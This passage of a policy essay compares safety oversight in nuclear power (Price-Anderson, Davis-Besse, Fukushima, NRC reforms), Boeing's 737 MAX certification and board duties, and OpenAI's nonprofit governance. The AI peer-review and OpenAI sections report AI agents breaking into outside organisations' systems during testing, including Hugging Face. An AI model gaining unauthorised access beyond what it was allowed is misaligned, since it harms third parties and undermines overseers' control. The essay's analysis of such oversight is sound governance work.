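The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 makes utilities financially liable for accidents at one another's reactors. As of July 2025, each reactor site had to carry $500 million of private insurance against claims by the public. If claims from an accident exceed that amount, every reactor's owner must contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. The NRC counts 95 reactors in the scheme, one of which no longer operates. With the site's own insurance and a possible 5% surcharge on the contributions, more than $16 billion would be available.

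So a company with ten reactors could owe around $1.6 billion for an accident at somebody else's plant. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) explains that the law limits payments to $24.7 million per reactor each year. At that rate, collecting the full amount would take more than six years, which protects the owners but could keep victims waiting.

The law also caps what the industry owes, to encourage private investment. If damages exceeded the cap, Congress would have to decide whether to provide more, and the Act doesn't specify where the money would come from. No American accident has come near the limit. Three Mile Island cost the insurers about $71 million, including legal costs. But in 2016 the Japanese government estimated that compensation alone for the Fukushima disaster would cost nearly 8 trillion yen, or about $70 billion. An American accident on that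 scale would exhaust the fund several times over, and taxpayers or the victims would bear the rest. The pool gives each company a reason to watch the others, but the cap weakens that reason for the most severe accidents.

### Davis-Besse and Fukushima

In 2001 the NRC was worried about cracks in the tubes that pass through the lid of some reactor vessels. It wanted Davis-Besse, the plant where the valve had stuck in 1977, to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. The owner, FirstEnergy, asked for more time, and the NRC let the reactor run about six weeks longer. On 5 March 2002 workers found that leaking acid had eaten a hole the size of a football in the lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold back the reactor's high-pressure water. The NRC's *Improvements Resulting From Davis-Besse Incident* describes this as the near-failure of one of the three barriers between the fuel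 and the outside world.

The NRC's inspector general reported that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were concerned about the cost of a shutdown to FirstEnergy. ENR's *NRC Chairman Blasts IG Report on Ohio Nuclear Plant* describes the agency chairman's sharp criticism of that report. But three engineers consulted by GAO also thought the NRC's stated reasons for the delay "lacked credibility", according to CBS News. The NRC had the legal power to close the plant, a safety reason to do so, and inspectors on site, but it still allowed the delay for the owner's convenience.

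Nuclear Engineering International reported that the corrosion had been visible since at least 1998 and that FirstEnergy had missed several chances to find it. An NRC task force concluded that the plant, the industry and the agency had all failed to review relevant experience properly. Spreading that experience was one of INPO's main jobs, so peer review failed here too. NRC inspectors and peer reviewers both rely largely on what a plant shows them, and FirstEnergy admitted that employees had made false statements to the NRC to keep the reactor running. The admission was part of a 2006 agreement in which the company agreed to pay $28 million to avoid prosecution, on top of an NRC fine of more than $5 million.

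In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan and cut off the power that cooled its reactors, and three of them melted down. An inquiry appointed by the Japanese parliament reported the next year that the disaster was man-made and resulted from collusion between the government, the regulators and the plant's owner, TEPCO. The company and its regulator had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cause a total loss of power. The regulator did not make TEPCO fix this, and the inquiry found that the industry had repeatedly lobbied to delay or weaken new safety rules.

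Those findings fit Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The regulator also belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement Congress had abandoned in 1974. Japan's utilities had their own peer-review body by then, partly modelled on INPO, but it could not make up for a regulator that the companies didn't fear.

### The NRC since 2025

On 23 May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations and to decide on any new reactor within 18 months (White House, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). The NRC charges applicants by the hour, and the order enforces the deadlines by capping the hours the agency can bill. The new rules must also balance safety against the benefits of nuclear energy to the economy and national security (White House, *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, 2025). Behr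 reported that nuclear experts feared "serious consequences" if the line between promoting and regulating reactors blurred (*Trump forces showdown over nuclear regulation*, 2025).

Three weeks later Trump fired one of the five commissioners, Christopher Hanson, in a brief email that gave no reason. A White House spokeswoman said organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction" (NPR, *President Trump fires a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission*). Hanson said he was fired without cause and contrary to law, Utility Dive reported. The dismissal may have been illegal at the time, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can fire the heads of agencies like the NRC at will, so the commissioners now have no more protection from dismissal than the head of the FDA.

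This may matter less than it seems. The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the five commissioners with a single administrator the president could remove, because it thought the NRC was badly run and that nobody was clearly in charge. The NRC also still has a legal duty to protect the public, and courts can overturn licences that violate that duty. The Regulatory Review nevertheless argues that accidents are now more likely, because the agency was already struggling with new reactor designs and has lost some of its ability to resist pressure. Other events in 2026 seem to strengthen that warning.

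In a September letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) published, two senior Democrats in Congress, Marcy Kaptur and Patty Murray, counted 27 new sets of rules under the president's order. They asked how the NRC would notice if the combined changes made plants less safe. One proposal would drop the requirement to keep radiation doses as low as reasonably achievable in favor of fixed thresholds. That month GAO's *Nuclear Power* reported that the agency had lost a net total of about 500 staff in two years. In November the NRC narrowed the role of its independent committee of safety experts to new designs and other significant issues, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's chairman supported the change.

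Some of this is sensible, since a small reactor with a familiar design may not need years of study, and Congress had told the NRC in 2024 to work more efficiently. But Carpenter's research on drug approvals suggests that decisions made just before a deadline can be worse. Another new rule directly weakens the 1974 split. The NRC will let companies applying for a commercial licence use a demonstration reactor's earlier authorisation by the Energy Department or the Pentagon as evidence. The Energy Department also funds and promotes new reactors, so its judgement of their safety deserves an especially careful second look.

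### A peer-review body for AI

An AI version of INPO would send experienced engineers from several developers to examine how another developer tests its models, guards them against theft and supervises its AI agents. These inspectors would understand the work better than most officials could. The industry is also small enough to make this practical. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) points out that rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, and that their huge data centres and scarce chips make the comparison with nuclear power appealing.

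AI developers are partly exposed to each other's accidents. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into another company's systems, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and eventually found four cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. This kind of learning from another company's incident failed before Three Mile Island. A disaster caused by one developer's model could also lead to harsh laws for all of them. But a smaller failure may help competitors, because a customer who loses faith in one company's model can quickly switch to another's. The developers also have no equivalent of the Price-Anderson pool, so none has to pay for another's accident.

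Competition is the largest obstacle to peer review among AI companies. An engineer from Google who spent two weeks inside Anthropic might learn how it trains its models and what it plans to release, and would take that knowledge back to Google. A review body with only permanent staff would reduce the problem but lose some current expertise. It could also review only subjects such as security and accident reports, where companies can share a good deal without revealing how to build a better model.

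That would leave out the hardest decisions. When INPO told a utility to train its operators better, the advice usually made the plant more reliable and more profitable. But a developer that followed advice to delay a model for three months could lose customers to a rival. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that each laboratory can slow its own work but none can slow the others. If the developers agreed to hold models back, they might also break competition law, unless the government gave them permission.

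Reviews of AI developers would also need to move faster. INPO's first warning about Peach Bottom came more than two years before the shutdown, and the plant had the same two reactors throughout. An AI developer might replace its main model several times in that period. Inspectors who stayed at the company could keep up better than visiting teams, and some developers have promised outside evaluators that kind of access.

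A peer body for AI would also need a regulator behind it. The NRC can license reactor operators, post inspectors at their plants and order them to shut down, but no American agency has this combination of powers over AI developers. Belfield suggests letting only companies that accept oversight buy large numbers of advanced chips. Insurers could also put pressure on developers if the law required them to carry cover, as it does reactor owners. Without some such pressure, a developer that disliked its grade could leave the peer body.

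Peer review might come first, with the legal powers added later. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that banking supervision began as an agreement among the banks and later became law. But legislators might take a voluntary body as proof that they needn't act, and its confidential grades could keep the public from seeing that it wasn't working. An AI peer-review body should at least be free to report a dangerous company directly to the government, whereas in 1988 Pate had to ask Philadelphia Electric to pass his letter on to the NRC.

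## Boeing's 737 MAX and the duties of a board

No company can sell an airliner in the United States until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified it, but Boeing's own employees do much of the certifying on the agency's behalf. They approved the 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017 with badly designed flight-control software. The software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. Shareholders then sued Boeing's directors for neglecting safety, and the directors' insurers paid Boeing $237.5 million to settle the case.

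### Why Boeing employees certify Boeing aircraft

The FAA has relied on company staff for certification work for more than 50 years. Under the current programme, which took full effect in 2009, it authorises manufacturers to run certification units staffed by their own employees. During the MAX project, the employees in Boeing's unit were called authorised representatives. A representative might check that a wiring design meets the fire rules, or watch a test and sign off the results. The FAA reviews some of this work, concentrating on the riskier items, and issues the final certificate. It remains legally responsible for the decision, but Boeing pays the representatives and decides which of them to promote.

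There are good reasons for this arrangement. The engineers who design a flight-control system usually understand it better than any official, and aviation authorities in other countries delegate for the same reason. Manufacturers also don't have to wait for a busy official to sign every drawing. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that the agency would need about 10,000 more employees and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself. The safety record also seemed to support delegation. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines flew more than ten million flights a year and had one passenger death in that whole period.

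The FAA meant to delegate familiar, low-risk items and examine new or critical ones itself. On the MAX it initially delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks, but by November 2016, four months before it approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says* reported that Republican members called it "partisan". But the report's findings about the software are harder to dismiss as partisan because they rely heavily on Boeing's own emails and engineering records.

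Representatives also showed early signs of struggling to serve both the FAA and Boeing. In a 2015 settlement over safety and quality problems, Boeing paid $12 million, and the FAA made the two most senior people in the certification unit promise not to advocate for the company. In a Boeing survey a year later, 39% of the representatives who replied said they had felt undue pressure, and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it.

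### How MCAS changed

Boeing was in a hurry to compete with Airbus's new A320neo, so it updated the 737, a 1960s design, instead of developing a new plane. The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward and higher. In some manoeuvres the engines tended to push the nose up, which can make a wing lose lift and stall. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose back down automatically by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

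Boeing also wanted pilots of older 737s to be able to fly the MAX without simulator training, which would cost airlines time and money. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of at least $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required such training, and by 2017 Southwest had ordered 200. In June 2013 Boeing employees agreed to describe MCAS as an addition to an existing system, because presenting it as new might have a "greater certification and training impact". An authorised representative agreed to the plan, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found no evidence that the representative told the FAA.

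A basic weakness of delegated review is that the regulator relies on the manufacturer to tell it which items are riskiest, and it needs to know this to keep those items for itself.

Boeing already had evidence that MCAS could be dangerous. In a simulator in 2012, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and called the result "catastrophic". The FAA assumes in its guidance that pilots will respond within four seconds. Boeing recorded the result in at least six versions of an internal document, and at least four authorised representatives knew about it. The committee found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. Boeing maintained that it had no obligation to share the document.

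MCAS was originally meant to act only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres. It activated only if it detected both a high nose angle and strong forces on the aircraft, and it could move the stabiliser by about 0.6 degrees. Then flight tests showed that the MAX also handled poorly near a stall at low speed. On 30 March 2016 two senior managers approved a more powerful version. This version could activate without detecting strong forces, and it could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees each time. If the pilot corrected the movement, MCAS could activate again a few seconds later.

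The aircraft had two sensors that measured the angle of the nose against the oncoming air, but MCAS used only one of them at a time. A representative had asked in December 2015 whether the failure of a single sensor could cause trouble. Boeing did not redo its analysis of possible failures after the redesign. Michael Teal, the chief project engineer and one of the managers who approved the redesign, later told the committee he hadn't known that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that the test pilot had reacted so slowly. The engineers he relied on did not formally report to him, though he said that in a sense they all did.

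Within hours of the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot, Mark Forkner, asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA agreed, but the officials who gave permission did not learn about the redesign until after the first crash. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's own flight-test staff had known about it, although key certification engineers had not. The FAA's failure to share information internally therefore contributed to the problem, along with Boeing's secrecy.

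In June 2016, after a test flight in which MCAS worked against the pilot, a representative raised concerns about faulty sensor readings. Boeing's test pilots dismissed them. The representative had identified the central danger more than two years before anyone died, but did not tell the FAA. The committee found that in several such cases the rules did not require representatives to do so.

### The two crashes

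On 28 October 2018 a mechanic in Bali replaced a sensor on a MAX belonging to the Indonesian airline Lion Air. Indonesia's final accident report found that the replacement, which a Florida repair shop had calibrated wrongly, read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down on the next flight, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser's motor, and they landed safely. The captain did not record this step in the maintenance log. The next morning another crew countered MCAS more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

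The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors, including the design of MCAS, its absence from the manual, the badly calibrated sensor and the incomplete log entry. Boeing was not responsible for all of them, but airliners need to survive ordinary mistakes by mechanics and pilots, and one bad sensor should not have been able to make MCAS push the nose down again and again.

The FAA could have grounded the MAX at this point. Instead it told airlines to remind pilots how to respond when the stabiliser moves by itself, without naming MCAS. In December the agency estimated that, without a fix, the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

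On 10 March 2019 a sensor failed on an Ethiopian Airlines MAX shortly after take-off from Addis Ababa, and MCAS activated four times in six minutes. The pilots cut power to the stabiliser, as the FAA's instructions required, but the aircraft was moving too fast for them to turn the manual wheel, and they switched the power back on. The aircraft crashed, killing all 157 people on board. Ethiopia's final report blamed MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) agreed that MCAS was central, but thought that a bird had probably broken the sensor and that the report didn't adequately address how the crew flew the aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the crash. China, the European Union and Canada had already done so.

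The House committee called this "regulatory capture". Its best evidence is that FAA managers overruled their own technical experts in Boeing's favour on the MAX's rudder cables and on lightning protection for another Boeing aircraft. Repeated decisions of that kind could meet Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture. The approval of MCAS is weaker evidence, because officials who don't know a system is dangerous may approve it without favouring anyone.

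### The 2020 reform and the door plug

Congress changed the system in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers of large airliners must now give the FAA safety-critical information, including details of any system that can move the aircraft without the pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company chooses for its certification unit, and it can fine managers who interfere with them. It also can't delegate certain critical safety findings until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will react. These rules closely address what went wrong with MCAS, while still allowing the FAA to delegate certification work to manufacturers.

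The cultural problem persisted after the law passed. The law set up a panel of experts to examine Boeing's certification unit, and in February 2024 the panel reported that employees could still face retaliation from managers.

By then another MAX had been in a serious accident. On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines plane at about 16,000 feet. All 177 people on board survived. The NTSB found that workers at Boeing's factory had removed the plug to repair rivets, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place or recorded the job. It blamed Boeing for inadequate training, guidance and oversight, and found that the FAA's inspections had been ineffective.

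Delegation was not an obvious cause, because the FAA itself had issued this aircraft's final airworthiness certificate, as it had insisted on doing for each new MAX since 2019. But an inspector can't easily see bolts behind the interior wall of a finished aircraft, and has no reason to look for them if the repair wasn't recorded. Even a fully independent check depends on honest and complete factory records. The FAA limited MAX production after the accident, then in September 2025 let Boeing issue some of the final certificates again.

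### What Delaware law asks of directors

Delaware law covers the directors of many large American companies, including Boeing. Courts there rarely hold directors liable for business decisions that turn out badly if they acted in good faith and took reasonable care to inform themselves. Most companies also protect directors from paying damages for carelessness. But this protection doesn't cover bad faith, which can include failing to oversee the company's risks.

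The duty takes its name from *Caremark*, a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had made illegal payments to doctors. Directors can breach it by making no real attempt to set up a system that would bring important problems to the board's attention, or by knowingly ignoring the warnings of a system they have. The judge in *Caremark* thought such claims would be extremely hard to win, and for more than two decades shareholders who brought them seldom got past the first stage of a lawsuit.

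*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) made the duty more demanding. Three people died after Blue Bell, an ice cream company, sold products contaminated with the bacterium listeria. Managers had received reports of contamination, but according to the complaint the board had no food safety committee and no regular process for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors must make a good-faith effort to oversee a risk this central to the business. Blue Bell argued that it followed food safety regulations and that managers sometimes told the board about operations, but the court said neither fact showed that the board was overseeing food safety.

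### The suit against Boeing's directors

Public pension funds from New York and Colorado brought the main case against Boeing's board. It was a derivative suit, in which shareholders sue on the company's behalf because its directors won't. The funds had first obtained more than 630,000 pages of company records under a Delaware law that lets shareholders inspect them.

On 7 September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the central claims against the directors proceed. At this stage the court had to assume that the shareholders' factual claims were true. The shareholders described a board with no committee responsible for aircraft safety, an audit committee that concentrated on financial risk, and no regular discussion of safety at its meetings. Managers sometimes mentioned safety, but the board had no rule requiring them to report on it. It also had no reliable way to hear from worried employees,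 such as the plant supervisor who told managers in June 2018 that he was hesitant to put his family on a Boeing aircraft.

The shareholders also had a strong claim that the board had ignored a warning. The board held its first call about the Lion Air crash more than three weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. Zurn found it reasonable to infer that the directors had treated the crash as a public relations problem instead of asking whether the aircraft was safe. She therefore allowed the case to proceed on both kinds of breach.

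In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the ruling in a series of recent Delaware cases in which product safety failures exposed directors to possible personal liability. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) advised boards to document their safety oversight in a form they could show to shareholders. This is sensible, since a court will find it hard to believe that directors oversaw safety if they kept no record of it. But a board might also protect itself by holding regular meetings and keeping good minutes while asking few difficult questions. In 2025 Delaware limited shareholders' inspection rights mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers, so future plaintiffs may find it harder to see directors' emails to each other.

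The parties agreed to settle in November 2021, and Zurn approved the deal the following February. The directors admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing themselves. Their insurers paid $237.5 million, about 1% of the roughly $20 billion that the MAX crisis had cost Boeing by then. The money, less the lawyers' fees, went to Boeing because the suit belonged to the company, and the families of the dead received nothing from the settlement. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation or product safety and to appoint an ombudsman for employees who do certification work, changes that could help passengers.

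### What the duty leaves out

Those families could not have brought the case themselves, because directors owe the duty of oversight to the company and its shareholders. The court therefore asked whether the board had failed Boeing. Directors of a public benefit corporation must also consider the people their company affects, but in Delaware those people can't sue to enforce that duty either.

The families could sue Boeing for damages, and Boeing settled most of their claims. In November 2025, the first jury to decide one of these claims awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, who died in the Ethiopian crash. Such suits compensate families and give companies a reason to be careful, but passengers can't use them to make a board supervise safety before a crash.

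In January 2021 the Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the United States, on the basis that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. The department agreed to drop the charge after three years if Boeing paid $2.5 billion and improved its compliance programme. Of that money, $1.77 billion went to airlines and $500 million to the families of the crash victims. Forkner, one of the two pilots, was the only person to stand trial over MCAS, and a jury acquitted him.

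In May 2024, four months after the door-plug accident, prosecutors said Boeing had broken the agreement. Boeing then agreed to plead guilty, but Judge Reed O'Connor rejected the deal, partly because of how the independent monitor would be chosen. In May 2025 the department offered to drop the case. In return, Boeing would commit about $1.1 billion to fines, safety improvements and a further fund for the families, and would hire a compliance consultant instead of accepting an independent monitor. Many families objected. O'Connor had earlier ruled that they were legally victims of the alleged crime, and he shared some of their concerns, but he concluded that he lacked the authority to block the deal. He dismissed the case on 6 November 2025, so Boeing was never convicted.

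The board's duty is also limited because it requires directors to try to oversee safety, but not to do it well. Suppose Boeing's board had set up a safety committee in 2012, and engineers had told the committee about the test pilot's ten-second response but assured it that airline pilots would react faster. Suppose the directors had discussed this for an hour, believed the engineers and approved the schedule, and the same crashes had followed. The shareholders would probably have lost their case, because the directors had a system, listened to the warning and made an honest mistake. Similarly, an AI company's safety committee could read every test result and still approve a dangerous model without breaching this duty.

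The limit is reasonable because judges aren't aircraft engineers, and capable people might refuse to serve on boards if courts could punish every bad decision in hindsight. The duty is still useful because it makes it harder for directors to say that nobody told them. But Boeing's board had an aerospace safety committee from August 2019, more than four years before the door plug blew out.

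## OpenAI's nonprofit board

Boeing's directors owed their duties to the company and its shareholders, whereas a nonprofit with a duty to benefit humanity controls OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The nonprofit's board tested that control in November 2023 by firing the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned within five days. In 2025 two state attorneys general negotiated a new structure with OpenAI. A committee of the nonprofit can now halt the release of a model, although the public knows very little about how it uses that power.

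### A business controlled by a charity

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. Its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most valuable work better than people, benefits all of humanity. Donors paid for the early research, including co-founder Elon Musk, who gave about $38 million. But training large models soon cost far more than donors would give. In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary that could take investors' money and offer employees a financial stake.

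The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary. The directors chose their own successors, investors had no vote, and the subsidiary's duty to the mission came before any duty to make a profit. In its agreement with investors, the subsidiary advised them to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation". The first investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and the nonprofit would receive anything above that. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the subsidiary.

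The design assumed that people with nothing to gain from a dangerous product would be free to stop it. But the business needed large sums from investors who stood to profit. By 2023 Microsoft had committed about $13 billion and had a licence to OpenAI's technology. Employees were preparing to sell some of their stakes in a deal that valued the company at around $86 billion.

### Five days in November 2023

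Six people sat on the board that autumn. Three worked at OpenAI: Altman, the president Greg Brockman, and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The other three were the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner, and the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley. Sutskever and the three outsiders, a majority of the board, agreed to remove Altman.

The board fired Altman by video call on Friday 17 November and announced it almost at once. Its statement said he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*), but gave no example. Microsoft heard only shortly before the public did. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The board also removed Brockman as its chair, and he resigned from the company that evening, along with several senior researchers.

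On Saturday investors pressed the directors to bring Altman back. The chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, told staff that the decision to remove him had nothing to do with malfeasance or with the company's financial or safety practices, which ruled out the most obvious explanations but left the reason unclear.

Altman went to the office on Sunday to negotiate his return, but the talks failed. The board replaced Murati, who wanted him back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. Late that night Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI team at Microsoft and that colleagues could join them.

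By the end of Monday more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to accept that offer unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. Sutskever signed it too, and wrote publicly that he regretted his part in the firing.

The two sides reached a deal on Tuesday night. Altman would return as chief executive, and the new board would consist of D'Angelo, the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Larry Summers. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever lost their seats. Altman rejoined the board the following March.

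As part of the settlement, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of the findings. The firm concluded that the old board had acted within its discretion and had fired Altman because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. The full report remains private, and the directors who commissioned it owed their seats to the deal that brought Altman back, so outsiders have to take the summary largely on trust.

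### Why the board could not use its power

Nobody seriously disputed that the directors could fire Altman, since they had the votes and no shareholder could overrule them. But most of OpenAI's value lay in its researchers, and they could move to Microsoft, which had the computers and already had a licence to OpenAI's technology. The board would then have controlled an almost empty company while the researchers continued their work for a business with no duty to humanity.

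Toner reportedly told executives during the crisis that even the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. That is a defensible reading of a charity's duty. Closing OpenAI might have been a credible threat if it would have stopped the work, but after Nadella's offer the work would have continued at Microsoft.

The employees' motives are hard to separate. Many probably trusted Altman and were angry at how the board had treated him. They also stood to lose a lot of money if the company collapsed before they could sell their stakes. OpenAI's structure kept most directors from having a financial stake in the company but gave one to nearly everyone the board depended on, including the employees.

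The directors' silence greatly weakened their position. Shear, whom they had just appointed, reportedly threatened to leave unless they could document their reasons for firing Altman. In Bovens's terms, the board was Altman's forum, but it went almost straight to imposing consequences. WilmerHale found that it had not conducted a full inquiry or given Altman a chance to answer its concerns. The board then barely explained its decision to the employees and investors whose cooperation it needed.

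The board did have reasons it could have given. In 2024 Toner said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Taylor responded by citing the law firm's conclusions. Sutskever later testified that he had sent the outside directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a pattern of lying. Publishing some of this on the Friday Altman was fired might not have saved the decision, since the employees' financial interests would have been the same. But it would have given undecided staff something to weigh against their loyalty to Altman, and Microsoft might have hesitated to hire him.

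### The 2025 restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to free its business from the nonprofit's control. Two state attorneys general supervise the nonprofit as a charity, Delaware's because it is incorporated there and California's because it operates there, and OpenAI needed both not to object. After they intervened, OpenAI agreed in May 2025 to keep the nonprofit in charge, then negotiated the terms with them for several more months.

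The new structure took effect that October. The business became a public benefit corporation called OpenAI Group PBC, and the limits on investors' profits ended. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, worth $130 billion at the time, according to Route Fifty's *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025). By September 2026 the stake was worth nearly $200 billion.

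The foundation controls the company through a special class of shares, regardless of the size of that stake. These shares give it the sole power to appoint the company's directors and the power to remove them. The company also needs the foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell its main assets or let other shareholders vote on directors.

On most business questions, the company's directors can weigh profit against the mission. On safety and security, however, they may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The foundation's Safety and Security Committee oversees how the company develops and releases models. It can demand extra precautions for a model that has already met OpenAI's own risk thresholds, "up to and including halting the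 release", in the words of the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025).

The power to delay a model is easier to use than the power to fire the chief executive, which the board used in 2023. A three-week delay doesn't put the whole company in doubt, and it gives employees little reason to resign. But an order to abandon OpenAI's main product could cause another employee revolt.

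The only parties to the memorandum are the California attorney general and OpenAI's nonprofit, which agreed that the San Francisco Superior Court would settle their disputes. It gives no right to sue to employees, customers or anyone else whom a dangerous model might harm. Delaware's attorney general represents the beneficiaries of the state's nonprofits, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". She is elected by a state of about a million people, which is a strange way to represent humanity, but voters can at least remove her, and they cannot remove OpenAI's directors.

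Some of the protections are weaker than they look. The foundation keeps control only while it holds its special shares, which its board can give up. The foundation must give the California attorney general 21 days' notice before consenting to a change of control, and the state would have to study the deal and, if necessary, go to court in that time. The committee's power over the company also depends partly on a contract that OpenAI had to show California but has not published.

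### How a model reaches the public

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out how the company decides whether a model is safe enough to release. It concentrates on three dangers: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that greatly speeds up AI research. For each it defines a "high" level of capability, which calls for safeguards before release, and a "critical" level, which also calls for them during development.

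If tests suggest that a new model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, the results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a body of OpenAI staff. The group judges whether the model has reached the high level and whether the planned safeguards, such as filters that block certain answers, are good enough. It then makes a recommendation to the chief executive, Altman, or someone he has chosen, who decides for the company. Altman could release the model against the group's advice, but the foundation's committee can ask for more information, review his decision and stop the release.

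The committee therefore makes the final decision, but it enters the process late and relies on what the company tells it. Its chair, Zico Kolter, gave the best public evidence of what it does when he testified in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI in May 2026. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a group of lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring, he said that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, without pushback, and had caused other delays by asking for more data. The testimony shows that the committee has used its power, but Kolter did not say which models it had delayed or why. It is also unclear whether the committee had any part in shelving GPT-6.1 Astra.

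The committee's role is just as unclear in the most serious incident so far, when OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents were still being tested, but the committee's remit covers development as well as release, so it could in principle have required stricter isolation or closer monitoring. On 27 June 2026 OpenAI staff connected suspicious activity to the test but advised that stopping it "was not required". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier warning signs. OpenAI later said that the committee would oversee its investigation.

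As of September, OpenAI had also not revised its written framework since April 2025, though it had promised in August to update it. The framework therefore didn't mention the new corporate structure or the committee's power to stop a release. It also didn't specify safeguards for a model at the critical level, because OpenAI had planned to write those before any model reached that level. The company then judged that GPT-6 Astra had critical cyber capabilities and had to work out its precautions while the model was in development. Without a standard written beforehand, a chief executive has more room to be lenient when deciding on an expensive model.

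### Kolter, Christiano and the overlapping boards

For most of the first year after the restructuring, every member of the foundation's board except Kolter also sat on the company's board. The same people therefore supervised the business on behalf of humanity while running it partly for its investors. The memorandum requires them to take annual training on their separate duties, which the company's compliance officer helps teach. Two directors who joined both boards in 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI.

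Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, serves only on the foundation's board. He can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives the same information as its directors, but he cannot vote. This arrangement lets him follow the business without taking on a duty to its shareholders.

In September 2026 Paul Christiano became the second director to serve only on the foundation's board, about seven weeks before the deadline for appointing one. He led alignment research at OpenAI until 2021 and later worked on testing advanced models for the US government. Christiano is a member of the safety committee but not its chair, and a non-voting observer on the company's board. The OpenAI Foundation says he remains an adviser at the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from all model evaluations and from anything concerning OpenAI.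 The recusal is a reasonable answer to the conflict of interest, but it deprives the government of one of its leading experts on such evaluations.

Christiano doesn't seem likely to defer to the company on safety. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at about 4% in the next year and 15% in the next three. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to make that risk acceptable, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour and results they can verify. But he and Kolter are two part-time directors. The foundation has hired staff to run its charitable programmes, but there is no public sign that it has staff to help the committee oversee the business. During the trial Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and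 the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", which is odd because the nonprofit is supposed to check the company's safety decisions.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk left OpenAI's board in 2018 and now controls a competing AI business. In 2024 he sued, arguing that OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charitable purpose he had donated to support. His case tested whether anyone besides an attorney general could enforce that purpose.

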